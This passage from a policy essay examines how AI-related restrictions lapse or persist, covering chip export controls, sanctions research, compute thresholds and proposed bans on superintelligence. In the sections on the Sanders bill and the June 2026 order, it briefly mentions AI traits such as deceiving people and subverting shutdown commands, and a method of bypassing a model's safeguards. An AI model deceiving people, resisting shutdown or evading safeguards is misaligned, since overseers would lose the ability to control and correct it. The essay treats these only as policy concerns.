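- train the network on them; and
- use the trained network to find the object by matching its rotational pattern.

BIS could extend the control for a second and a third year, but only if the United States had proposed it to an international regime, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement. Any extension after that required the head of BIS to determine that it served national security or foreign policy, and to publish the determination.

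| Date | What BIS did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2020 | Imposed the control for a year | Possible military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy |
| 6 January 2021 | Extended it for a year | The pandemic had prevented Wassenaar's 2020 meeting |
| 6 January 2022 | Extended it for a second year | Wassenaar had too little time for the proposal in 2021 |
| 6 January 2023 | Published no extension | None |

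Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021), a law firm's note, gives the background to the first extension of these controls, and *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains the second. BIS based both extensions on the progress of negotiations and presented no new evidence about how dangerous the software was.

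The control then appears to have lapsed. *Published 2023* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of that year's rules, includes no extension. In June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave 6 January 2023 as the end date, and BIS had not amended the table since January 2022. BIS seems not to have announced the lapse, and it left the expired entry in the regulations, along with another that expired in November 2016, for an epoxy that hides components from X-rays. An exporter who missed the date column could easily think that both controls still applied.

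Wassenaar's members met in December 2022, a month before the deadline, but the software does not appear in BIS's summary of what it adopted from that meeting. Agreement would have been difficult, because Wassenaar makes decisions by consensus and Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, is a member.

The software control is the best example of an expiry date working on an AI restriction. The expiry date ended a control that the United States had failed to make international, and nobody had to argue that the software was safe. However, extending the control needed only a published finding from one official, so the lapse suggests that BIS did not value it very highly. If BIS had put AI chips in the same series in October 2022, the same official would have faced that choice in October 2025 and would probably have extended the control.

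BIS can also lengthen the interval between renewals. Its temporary denial orders, which bar named parties from export transactions, could once be renewed for at most 180 days at a time. In August 2023 BIS allowed itself to seek renewals of up to a year in certain circumstances. The orders still expire, but officials have to justify some of them only half as often.

### What the sanctions data show

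International sanctions provide many more cases. Researchers call the government or organisation that imposes a sanction the "sender" and the country under it the "target". *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) covers 399 cases imposed by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations, including those already in force in 1990. Senders had lifted more than 73 per cent of them by 2018.

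*International Sanctions Termination (IST) dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2021) draws mainly on the official documents that impose, extend, change and remove sanctions, whereas earlier datasets relied on press reports. It records whether each sanction had an expiry date, a review provision or termination requirements, meaning conditions for lifting it. If several senders restrict the same country, each counts as a separate case. The United States accounts for 245 of the cases, or about 61 per cent, so American practice weighs heavily in the overall results.

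Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions tended to end sooner when the sender clearly stated the requirements for ending them. Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or invested in monitoring.

The result on changed goals is the most relevant to drift, and it has at least two explanations. A new goal may keep a sanction in place after the target has met the old one. But a sanction that lasts 20 years also has more time to acquire new goals than one that lasts 20 months, so longer duration may partly cause the changes. The result on monitoring is also ambiguous. Inspectors may discover breaches that justify keeping a sanction, or senders may pay for inspectors mainly in disputes they already expect to be long.

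A sanction that ends quickly has not necessarily succeeded. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel) reports that less than half of sanctions end with the target complying to some degree. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) cites another dataset in which only about 30 per cent ended with the sender fully or partly achieving its goal. In the other cases, senders gave up or settled for something else.

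Oskar Hedman tested success directly in a thesis on the 245 American cases. He expected clear termination requirements, review provisions and an oversight body to make sanctions more effective, and expiry dates to make them less effective. The results were mixed:

- Clear termination requirements raised the likelihood of success, especially for newly imposed sanctions.
- Review provisions seemed to lower it, but the result was not consistently significant.
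- Expiry dates and oversight bodies had no significant effect.

The first result fits a simple bargaining argument that a target is more likely to make a concession if it knows what it will get in return. A common objection to expiry dates is that the target will just wait. Hedman found no significant sign of that, although this doesn't prove that waiting never happens.

### Iran and a condition that inspectors could check

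The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows that sanctions can be lifted promptly when the conditions for lifting them are precise. Iran had to meet numerical limits on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and on its stock of enriched uranium. On 16 January 2016 international inspectors confirmed that Iran had met these limits, and the main nuclear sanctions ended or were loosened the same day.

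The condition did not bind later American governments. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring US sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept within the limits. He objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the Middle East, neither of which the agreement covered, and to the dates on which some of the nuclear limits would expire. He stated these aims openly, so this was a policy change and not drift. Even so, Iran received about two years of relief from the American sanctions for meeting the original condition.

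The agreement also let its members restore UN sanctions, but this power was due to expire in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025, when Iran had gone far beyond the agreement's limits, and the sanctions returned a month later. The deadline probably affected their timing, since the process took 30 days and they would have lost the option if they had waited another month. An expiry date can therefore prompt a government to tighten a restriction as well as to drop it.

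### The Security Council's time limits

The United Nations Security Council began putting time limits on many of its sanctions in 2000, largely because of its experience with Iraq. It had banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, with Kuwait free, it decided that it would lift the ban on Iraqi exports only once Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The trade sanctions lasted until May 2003, after the American-led invasion of Iraq.

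American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. If so, Iraq met a central part of the condition for lifting sanctions about 12 years before they ended. But Iraq had destroyed weapons secretly and obstructed inspectors, so other governments could not be sure. The United States had also changed its goal. Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations.

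The UN Security Council's voting rules made the problem worse. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Ending a sanction that has no expiry date takes a new resolution, so one permanent member can keep it in force indefinitely. With an expiry date, one permanent member can instead end the sanction by vetoing its extension.

In May 2000 the UN Security Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. They signed a peace agreement that December, and the embargo lapsed the following May. In Sierra Leone, diamond sales had paid for a rebel army, and in July 2000 the Council banned uncertified diamonds from the country for 18 months. It renewed the ban twice and let it lapse in June 2003, after Sierra Leone's war had ended and its government had gained more control of the diamond trade.

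The Council did not apply time limits to everything. Its December 2000 measures against the Taliban and Osama bin Laden had a 12-month limit. In January 2002, four months after the 11 September attacks, it replaced that limit with a review after 12 months. The listed options were to continue the measures or improve them, not to end them. The al-Qaeda sanctions that grew out of the 2002 resolution are still in force. The Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea also had no expiry date.

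### Jackson-Vanik and the condition Russia met

The Jackson-Vanik amendment had an unusually clear condition for lifting it, yet Congress took 18 years to stop applying it to Russia after a president found that Russia had fully complied. The amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating or charged them more than a nominal tax for leaving. Congress was responding to a 1972 Soviet tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews.

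The law gave a country two ways to get normal tariffs. The president could report every six months that it fully complied, or he could waive the restriction for a year at a time if he had assurances that emigration would become freer. Either way, the country stayed subject to the amendment unless Congress exempted it.

At first the condition may have been counterproductive. The Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. It rose to 51,000 in 1979, when the Soviet government wanted an arms treaty and better trade terms, then fell to under 1,000 in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev's government opened the borders at the end of the decade. The amendment's contribution is hard to judge because Gorbachev was also changing most other Soviet policies.

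What happened next is clearer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1990 | President George H. W. Bush issues the first waiver for the Soviet Union |
| May 1991 | The Soviet parliament passes a law allowing emigration |
| June 1992 | Russia receives normal tariffs under a waiver |
| September 1994 | President Clinton finds Russia in full compliance |
| August 2012 | Russia joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
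| December 2012 | Congress removes Russia from the amendment |

By 1992 the lifting condition had had most of its practical effect, because Russian exporters were paying normal tariffs. The law still required a report every six months, and being subject to that requirement was an insult to Russia. Members of Congress found new uses for the requirement. When President George W. Bush asked them to release Russia from it in the early 2000s, some objected because Moscow had banned American poultry, and others raised human rights or intellectual property. These objections were unrelated to emigration, so the purpose had drifted without any change to the text.

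Congress lifted the amendment for Russia when it began to hurt American companies. WTO members must normally give each other unconditional access to their lowest standard tariffs, and the amendment made Russia's access conditional. As long as it applied, American exporters could not claim all the benefits of Russia's WTO membership. But Congress attached a new restriction to the repeal, imposing visa bans and asset freezes on Russians involved in the 2009 death in a Moscow jail of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud.

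The amendment was flawed because meeting its condition suspended the restriction but did not repeal it. Congress had to act to end it permanently, and each member who wanted something from Russia had a reason to wait.

### How far the evidence carries over to chips

Sanctions with clear conditions may end sooner partly because they deal with easier problems. A sender that wants a deposed president restored can state that as a condition, and may get it within months. A sender worried about a rival's long-term power will find it harder to write a condition and to get a concession. The sanctions on Ethiopia and Eritrea had an expiry date and those on North Korea did not, but the disputes would have differed greatly in length however the sanctions were worded. A fairer test would compare sanctions with similar goals and targets.

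The al-Qaeda sanctions offer a closer comparison, because the Security Council replaced their expiry date with a review. But the attacks of 11 September had also made the danger far more serious, so the change of wording doesn't explain why the sanctions lasted.

A more certain weakness of expiry dates is that governments routinely renew restrictions. American presidents have renewed the national emergency behind many of the Iran sanctions every year since 1979. A renewal requirement matters mainly when someone can block renewal. Since 2015 the European Union has had to renew its economic sanctions on Russia every six months, with the agreement of every member state, which gives each one a chance to bargain. Most members wanted to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen, so in December 2025 the EU used a different legal power to freeze them indefinitely. A single government could no longer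 release them by refusing to renew the freeze.

Chip controls also differ from most sanctions in their aim. Governments usually impose sanctions to change what another government does, and they offer relief in return. BIS uses chip controls mainly to deny China a capability and does not demand anything in exchange for lifting them. A promise to lift them therefore has less obvious bargaining value, so Hedman's finding about success may not apply.

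The conditions for Iran and Iraq were also about capabilities, so the distinction isn't absolute. Iran's condition worked for a time because inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, while Iraq's failed partly because inspectors could not confirm that weapons no longer existed. A condition on how China's armed forces use chips would be more like Iraq's, because outsiders would have to establish that a particular use was not happening across a very large number of computers.

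Mistakenly ending a restriction is also harder to reverse with chips. Grauvogel and Attia note that the EU reimposed measures on Fiji and Togo after lifting them. Restoring a trade ban usually stops most of the benefit to the target, but a chip delivered during a lapse keeps working for years after the control returns. This is a reason for caution about letting a ban on chip sales expire by default. It applies much less to rented computing, which a provider can cut off at once.

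## Training-compute thresholds and proposed bans on advanced AI

Export controls limit which customers can get chips. Other rules apply to AI developers, usually once they have used more than a set amount of computing to train a model. The laws in force mostly require developers to test their models and report on them, while several proposals would ban some training. Many of these laws and proposals include a procedure for changing the compute threshold or a condition for lifting the ban, but BIS's chip rules have neither.

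### Four thresholds and who can change them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish safety plans.

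| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | How often | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 | Commerce secretary | "As needed on a regular basis" | One proposal, then revocation in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | "When necessary" | Still 10^25 in April 2026 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | California's legislature | Yearly recommendations from a state agency | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
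| RAISE Act | 10^26 | New York's legislature | No fixed schedule | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American threshold was a stopgap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that the commerce secretary was supposed to replace it after consulting other officials. In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26 for models and changed only the criteria for computing clusters, raising the minimum network speed for a cluster to be covered. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before BIS had finished the rule.

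Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it continues to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the Act sets no deadline after which it would clearly have failed in this duty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

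The EU Act also lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. That is closer to a condition for lifting a restriction than anything in the chip rules, although the Commission judges the reasons.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it will "accurately reflect technological developments". Legislators can ignore the advice, and the definition changes only if they pass a new law. The MTOPS limits of the 1990s showed that a number can stay in a statute after officials have stopped believing in it.

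### Why one number covers more models each year, and still misses some

A fixed threshold reaches more developers over time because the computing behind it gets cheaper. If a cluster of 1,000 H100s ran at its full 16-bit speed, it would reach the EU threshold in

10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^7 seconds

or about 117 days. The same number of B200s would need about 51 days.

The largest training runs grow even faster than chips improve, because developers also buy more of them. Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute. At that rate the largest runs become ten times bigger in

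6 × log₂(10) ≈ 20 months

so raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would offset less than two years of growth.

Whether regulators should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If a model trained with 10^25 operations can help someone build a weapon, it remains just as dangerous when a hundred companies can afford to train one, and the threshold should stay where it is. If the threshold is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, it has to rise as those models use more compute. The EU Act seems closer to the second purpose, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, leaving the threshold at 10^25 is the same kind of policy drift as keeping an outdated chip limit.

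Adding a test based on revenue or training cost can slow this down. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is exempt from most of them. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators passed it in June 2025, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a cost test keeps pace with the frontier without anyone revising it. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

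The same thresholds can miss capable models, because training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Caputo focuses on "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by using more compute each time they are run, none of which counts as training compute. He doubts that the EU Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" can be read to include it. He wrote in early 2025, when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs, and he thought that growth through scale might be ending. His argument doesn't depend on that prediction, since developers can train bigger models and also let them reason for longer.

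Distillation is another gap, since it can give a small model much of a large one's ability with far less computing. Ansari adds that governments rely on the figures developers report and have no independent way to check whether someone split a large training run across several sites. The Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25, which makes the EU threshold less important than if it were the only test, but California's regulators have no such power over a model under 10^26.

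### The Statement on Superintelligence

Campaigners have asked for much stronger restrictions. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, set two conditions instead of a time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Both texts appear in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate bill.

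The Statement is a short public appeal rather than a draft law, so it understandably does not specify who would decide whether its conditions hold. A legislator who wanted to use it would have to add many details. Climate scientists have a panel that reports on the state of their field, but AI researchers have no body that most of them would trust to declare a consensus. If "broad" were read strictly, a determined minority could keep the ban in place for decades, while a loose reading would let a government appoint a friendly committee and announce that the experts agreed.

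Public support is easier to measure but less stable. An opinion poll could show a majority in favour one year and against the next, and the results would depend heavily on the question asked. The two conditions also protect different things. Scientists might conclude that superintelligence is safe while most people still oppose it because they fear for their jobs, and the ban would then continue for reasons largely unrelated to safety. This would not be drift, because the signatories said openly that they wanted both conditions met.

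The wording "not lifted before" means that both conditions must hold before a government lifts the ban, but the Statement would not oblige a government to lift it even then.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines three restrictions:

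- a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity;
- a ban on any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons; and
- a temporary pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations.

The sponsors narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which some existing models arguably do.

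Only the pause has a condition for ending it. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. Afterwards, developers would still have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

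This condition is much easier to check than a scientific consensus, but it tracks a government department's staffing and rules rather than the safety of AI. The pause would continue if a president who disliked the new department left its top posts empty or Congress refused to fund it. Few agencies fill every post, so a court might have to decide what "fully staffed" means. The condition could also be too easy to meet, because a secretary sympathetic to the industry could hire quickly, issue weak rules and end the pause without learning anything more about the risks.

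Under the bill, the new secretary would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year, which is the most regular procedure for changing a threshold in any of the texts discussed here. But there would be no secretary during the first months of the pause, so the threshold would stay fixed while it was stopping the most work. The Standard mentions no criteria that the secretary would have to follow, so a secretary could raise the threshold to spare ordinary companies or lower it to cover more of them.

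For leading developers, the ban on precursor traits may matter more than the pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the ban already covers today's best models. The first listed trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors wrote in their press release that models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the ban does cover these models, ending the pause would free few of the most advanced systems, because the ban has no end date.

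The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement. A developer that removed every listed trait could presumably continue. This seems feasible for some traits, but the ability to do AI research is harder to remove, since a model that is very good at programming and mathematics will also be good at helping to build AI.

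Landes observes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only a new act of Congress could end the ban on superintelligence itself. The bill would also make it US policy to use measures such as export controls to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. BIS's chip rules would then have another purpose besides countering China's military modernisation, and no change in China's armed forces could satisfy it. Congress would, however, be adding this purpose by an open vote, unlike some of the purposes the chip rules have already acquired.

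Both versions of the bill are in committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but Trump can veto what they pass. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. In an interview linked by Reason, he suggested that the restriction should hold until "we have better control on the situation", a condition that almost any official could claim or deny had been met.

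### Other endings in Congress

Two more bills show how differently legislators can provide for ending the same kind of restriction. S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is a long time in AI, but Congress would then have to vote to keep the programme, and would have seven years of test results to consider.

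By contrast, Sanders's bill of March 2026 would impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted" to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, that legislation would have to require federal review of AI products, share the industry's gains with workers, keep utility bills and emissions from rising, let communities approve new sites and create union jobs. Even then, the moratorium would end only if a later law expressly terminated it.

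That last requirement leaves the list with almost no legal force. Congress can repeal any statute whenever it has the votes, so it could end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, or meet them all and leave the moratorium in force. The list might still matter politically, because it gives each group a reason to resist repeal until it gets what it wants. Members of Congress used Jackson-Vanik in much the same way to press unrelated demands after Russia had opened its borders, but here such demands would be in the text from the start.

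### An international cap that would have to fall

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would cap AI training. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the cap.

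The agreement would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had earlier described a global halt that would end once the field had "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". They accept that reaching this point might take decades of research. Justified confidence would require good evidence and not just agreement. But the US and Chinese governments, not the field, would have to decide when to resume, and each might suspect that the other wanted to do so because it expected to win.

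Reporting thresholds may need to rise as computing gets cheaper, but a safety cap may need to fall as more efficient methods let developers build dangerous systems with less computing. A cap of 10^24 operations that is safe today might not be safe in five years. Lowering it for that reason would be adaptation, even though it would subject far more companies and universities to inspection.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the Scher draft, and ask which would fail first as the cap falls. They think governments could keep control of chips in known facilities, and could track new chips because so few factories make them. Finding hidden facilities is the weak point. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. At full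 speed, a site just below that size could reach the cap in

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. Sales records and informants could fill part of the gap. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

If cheating became easy enough, governments might stop trusting each other to respect the cap and abandon it long before anyone had justified confidence in safety. That is a good reason to build the monitoring early, while dangerous systems still need large facilities. It also makes "decades" an optimistic estimate of how long a cap could hold.

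### How hard a ban should be to lift

People who want a ban to be hard to lift argue that lifting it too late would deprive the world of years of benefits, but if governments lift it too early and lose control of a superintelligence, they may never get a second chance. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). On this view, an expiry date is reckless because it would give companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake a fixed date to lobby for, and they could keep stockpiling chips until then.

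Others, including some advocates of a ban, fear that it would never end. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium under the halt they prefer, and as higher under an American government project to build advanced AI first. They also list delayed benefits among the halt's drawbacks. A halt requires considerable powers. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor where AI researchers work. A government could keep such powers for other uses after the original danger had passed.

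Reason objects more narrowly that the Sanders bill would punish developers for what a system could lead to, not for harm it had done, with prison terms that extend to reckless violations. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Trump objects that China would take the lead. The sponsors answer that their bill directs the government to seek an international ban, but the domestic pause would not wait for one.

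Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers could gather the evidence for lifting a ban while it was in force. To show that they could control a superintelligence, they would probably want to experiment on systems close to one. The Sanders bill would forbid anyone to develop or possess a system with a precursor trait, so a laboratory might not be able to keep a deceptive model even to study how to make it honest. Supporters can reply that researchers still understand existing models poorly and have years of useful work to do on weaker systems. If that work can provide the evidence, a strict ban could eventually be lifted. Otherwise, the ban would need an exception for supervised experiments, and the officials who granted it would largely decide whether the ban ever ended.

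## Why these restrictions lack lifting conditions

BIS has set no end date for its main chip rules, although it set one for its satellite-image software control in 2020 and has often set them for temporary relief from the chip rules. Several causes could explain this, but none fits every case.

### Goals with no end point

Drafters can write a lifting condition only for a goal that a government could reach and know it had reached. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead does not qualify, and other officials set similar goals. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo said the United States was "a couple years ahead of China" and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted in CSIS, 2025). The United States would meet that goal as long as it stayed ahead, but could never complete it, because China might catch up once the controls ended.

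The range of technologies that could be restricted was also open-ended. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds it somewhat contradictory that officials promised to restrict only a few technologies while naming quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as major security concerns.

The remote access rule has the same problem indirectly. It protects BIS's earlier chip controls, which have no stated end, so it is needed for as long as they last.

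But officials also left out lifting conditions when the goal was within reach. In January 2026 BIS wanted China's computing power not to exceed America's, and it already didn't. The government's June order responded to one method of bypassing one model's safeguards, which Anthropic blocked in under three weeks. A lifting condition would have been easy to write, at least for the June order.

### A measurable stand-in for an undefined harm

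In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) attribute the instability of the controls to a missing definition. Their account starts with studies at Baidu and OpenAI, which found that language models improve predictably as developers increase data, model size and computing power. The computing budget became a single measure of how advanced a model was. In 2020 the analyst Ben Buchanan argued that computing gave the United States a more durable advantage than data or algorithms, because few places make advanced chips and governments can block their export.

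Buchanan described computing power as a bottleneck. According to Gupta and Reddie, officials then treated it as a measure of danger, as if it showed how easily someone could turn an AI system into a weapon. For example, President Biden justified his 2023 order by pointing to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a developer's duties under the order depended on whether the developer had used 10^26 operations. No agency settled on a definition of "weaponization", so the government had no "testable target condition" for what the rules were supposed to stop.

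When officials have not agreed on which harm they want to prevent, the debate moves to things that people can count and price, such as chips and data centres. Companies with large investments in them can then steer the debate towards deals and industrial advantage. Gupta and Reddie call this "objective drift".

Gupta and Reddie's main evidence is two decisions from 2025. The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule because of its burden on industry and diplomacy, without discussing the misuse it was meant to prevent. Trump then allowed the H200 sales. Because nobody had defined weaponization, Gupta and Reddie write, "no stable evidentiary burden constrained its reversal." Officials did not have to show that the chips had become less dangerous or that the original fear was mistaken. Trump announced the H200 decision openly, so the term "objective drift" covers some explicit policy changes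 as well as drift.

A lifting condition is also hard to write when an agency has not said which misuse it fears, because it cannot then say what evidence would show that the danger has passed. Exporters can use total processing performance (TPP) to check whether a chip needs a licence, but TPP could not show that China's armed forces had given up a particular weapon.

Computing power may also be a poor measure of military danger. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia hardware with about a fourteenth of the H200's power. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Chip limits do little to restrict the use of such small models or datasets.

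Their own definition covers deliberately using an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", as well as any system immediately capable of such effects. Officials could test parts of this, such as whether a model can write working attack code. But the whole definition would almost never be satisfied as a lifting condition, because it covers so much of what armed forces do.

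The June 2026 order suggests that the missing definition matters more than the choice of measure. Lutnick used no computing threshold, but Harvard Law Review points out that he still did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

### Two other explanations for the reversals

Some researchers defend computing power as the best available means of controlling AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the best AI chips are rare, costly and hard to stockpile. They make up less than 1 per cent of all chips made with advanced processes. A government can withhold these chips far more easily than data or algorithms.

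This is a good reason to control chips, but it doesn't settle what the control is for. Under the same proposal, countries could import the best chips only if they joined an international AI agency and complied with its rules. A government can therefore control chips and still tell buyers how to regain access. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power is relevant and would keep hardware limits, but they would base those limits on tests of what AI systems can do.

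Another explanation for the reversals is a change of government, which fits the Diffusion Rule. But the new administration kept the rule's strategic aim of denying critical AI technology to adversaries, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

Other reversals happened under a single president. Trump's officials restricted the H20 and then released it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that they also required makers of chip-design software to get licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The stated purpose of the controls also changed under Biden. In 2022 BIS wrote about military modernisation, but in December 2023 Raimondo said the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial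 intelligence models". The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* describes confusion in the industry after her statement.

The H20 chip is a harder case for Gupta and Reddie. In April 2025 officials named a specific harm, the use of the chips in a Chinese supercomputer, and BIS had already defined a supercomputer in detail, including its physical volume. Three months later officials promised licences without showing that the risk had fallen, and the definition made no difference because nobody could require them to show it.

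Even requiring officials to give evidence may not be enough. GAO found the president's reports on the 1990s computer limits inadequate, but the limits rose anyway. Gupta and Reddie are probably right that no one can hold officials to an evidence requirement until the harm is defined, but they say less about who would enforce the requirement.

### Rules issued at speed

These restrictions may also lack lifting conditions partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tends to ask for comments late. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect within two weeks of its release, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chipmakers, filed its comments 14 weeks after the release. The December 2024 rule took effect three days before BIS opened it to comment. Once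 a rule is in effect, companies most urgently need to know how to comply, and asking what would end the rule can look like an attempt to reopen a settled decision.

Haste reasonably excuses the lack of lifting conditions in the first version of a rule and in the first days of the Anthropic order, but it doesn't explain why the later chip rules lack them too. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* describes consultations so extensive that BIS needed a full year between updates, which was plenty of time to add a sentence about how the controls might end.

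The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also set an end date when it acts quickly. It issued its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) without advance notice and comment, but still set the exact day the relief would end.

### The bargaining value of discretion

Officials who have promised to lift a control in return for one thing cannot easily trade it for another. The software licences and the affiliates rule both helped to secure rare earths. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also reportedly held back new controls on China during tariff talks. Some former officials objected that the United States used to refuse to negotiate on such terms.

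The cases involving friendly governments and American companies look similar. BIS had published what it required for a larger chip quota in the Diffusion Rule, but officials later negotiated with the UAE individually. Spencer Fane notes that the commitments Lutnick obtained from Anthropic were bilateral, which left other AI developers unsure what the government expected of them.

The value of open terms better explains why officials don't later add lifting conditions than why the first drafters left them out. The chip rules had no lifting condition in 2022, and there is little sign that Biden's officials meant to trade them away. Bargaining became common only in 2025. Congress also left a lifting condition out of the 1998 satellite law, while taking discretion away from the president.

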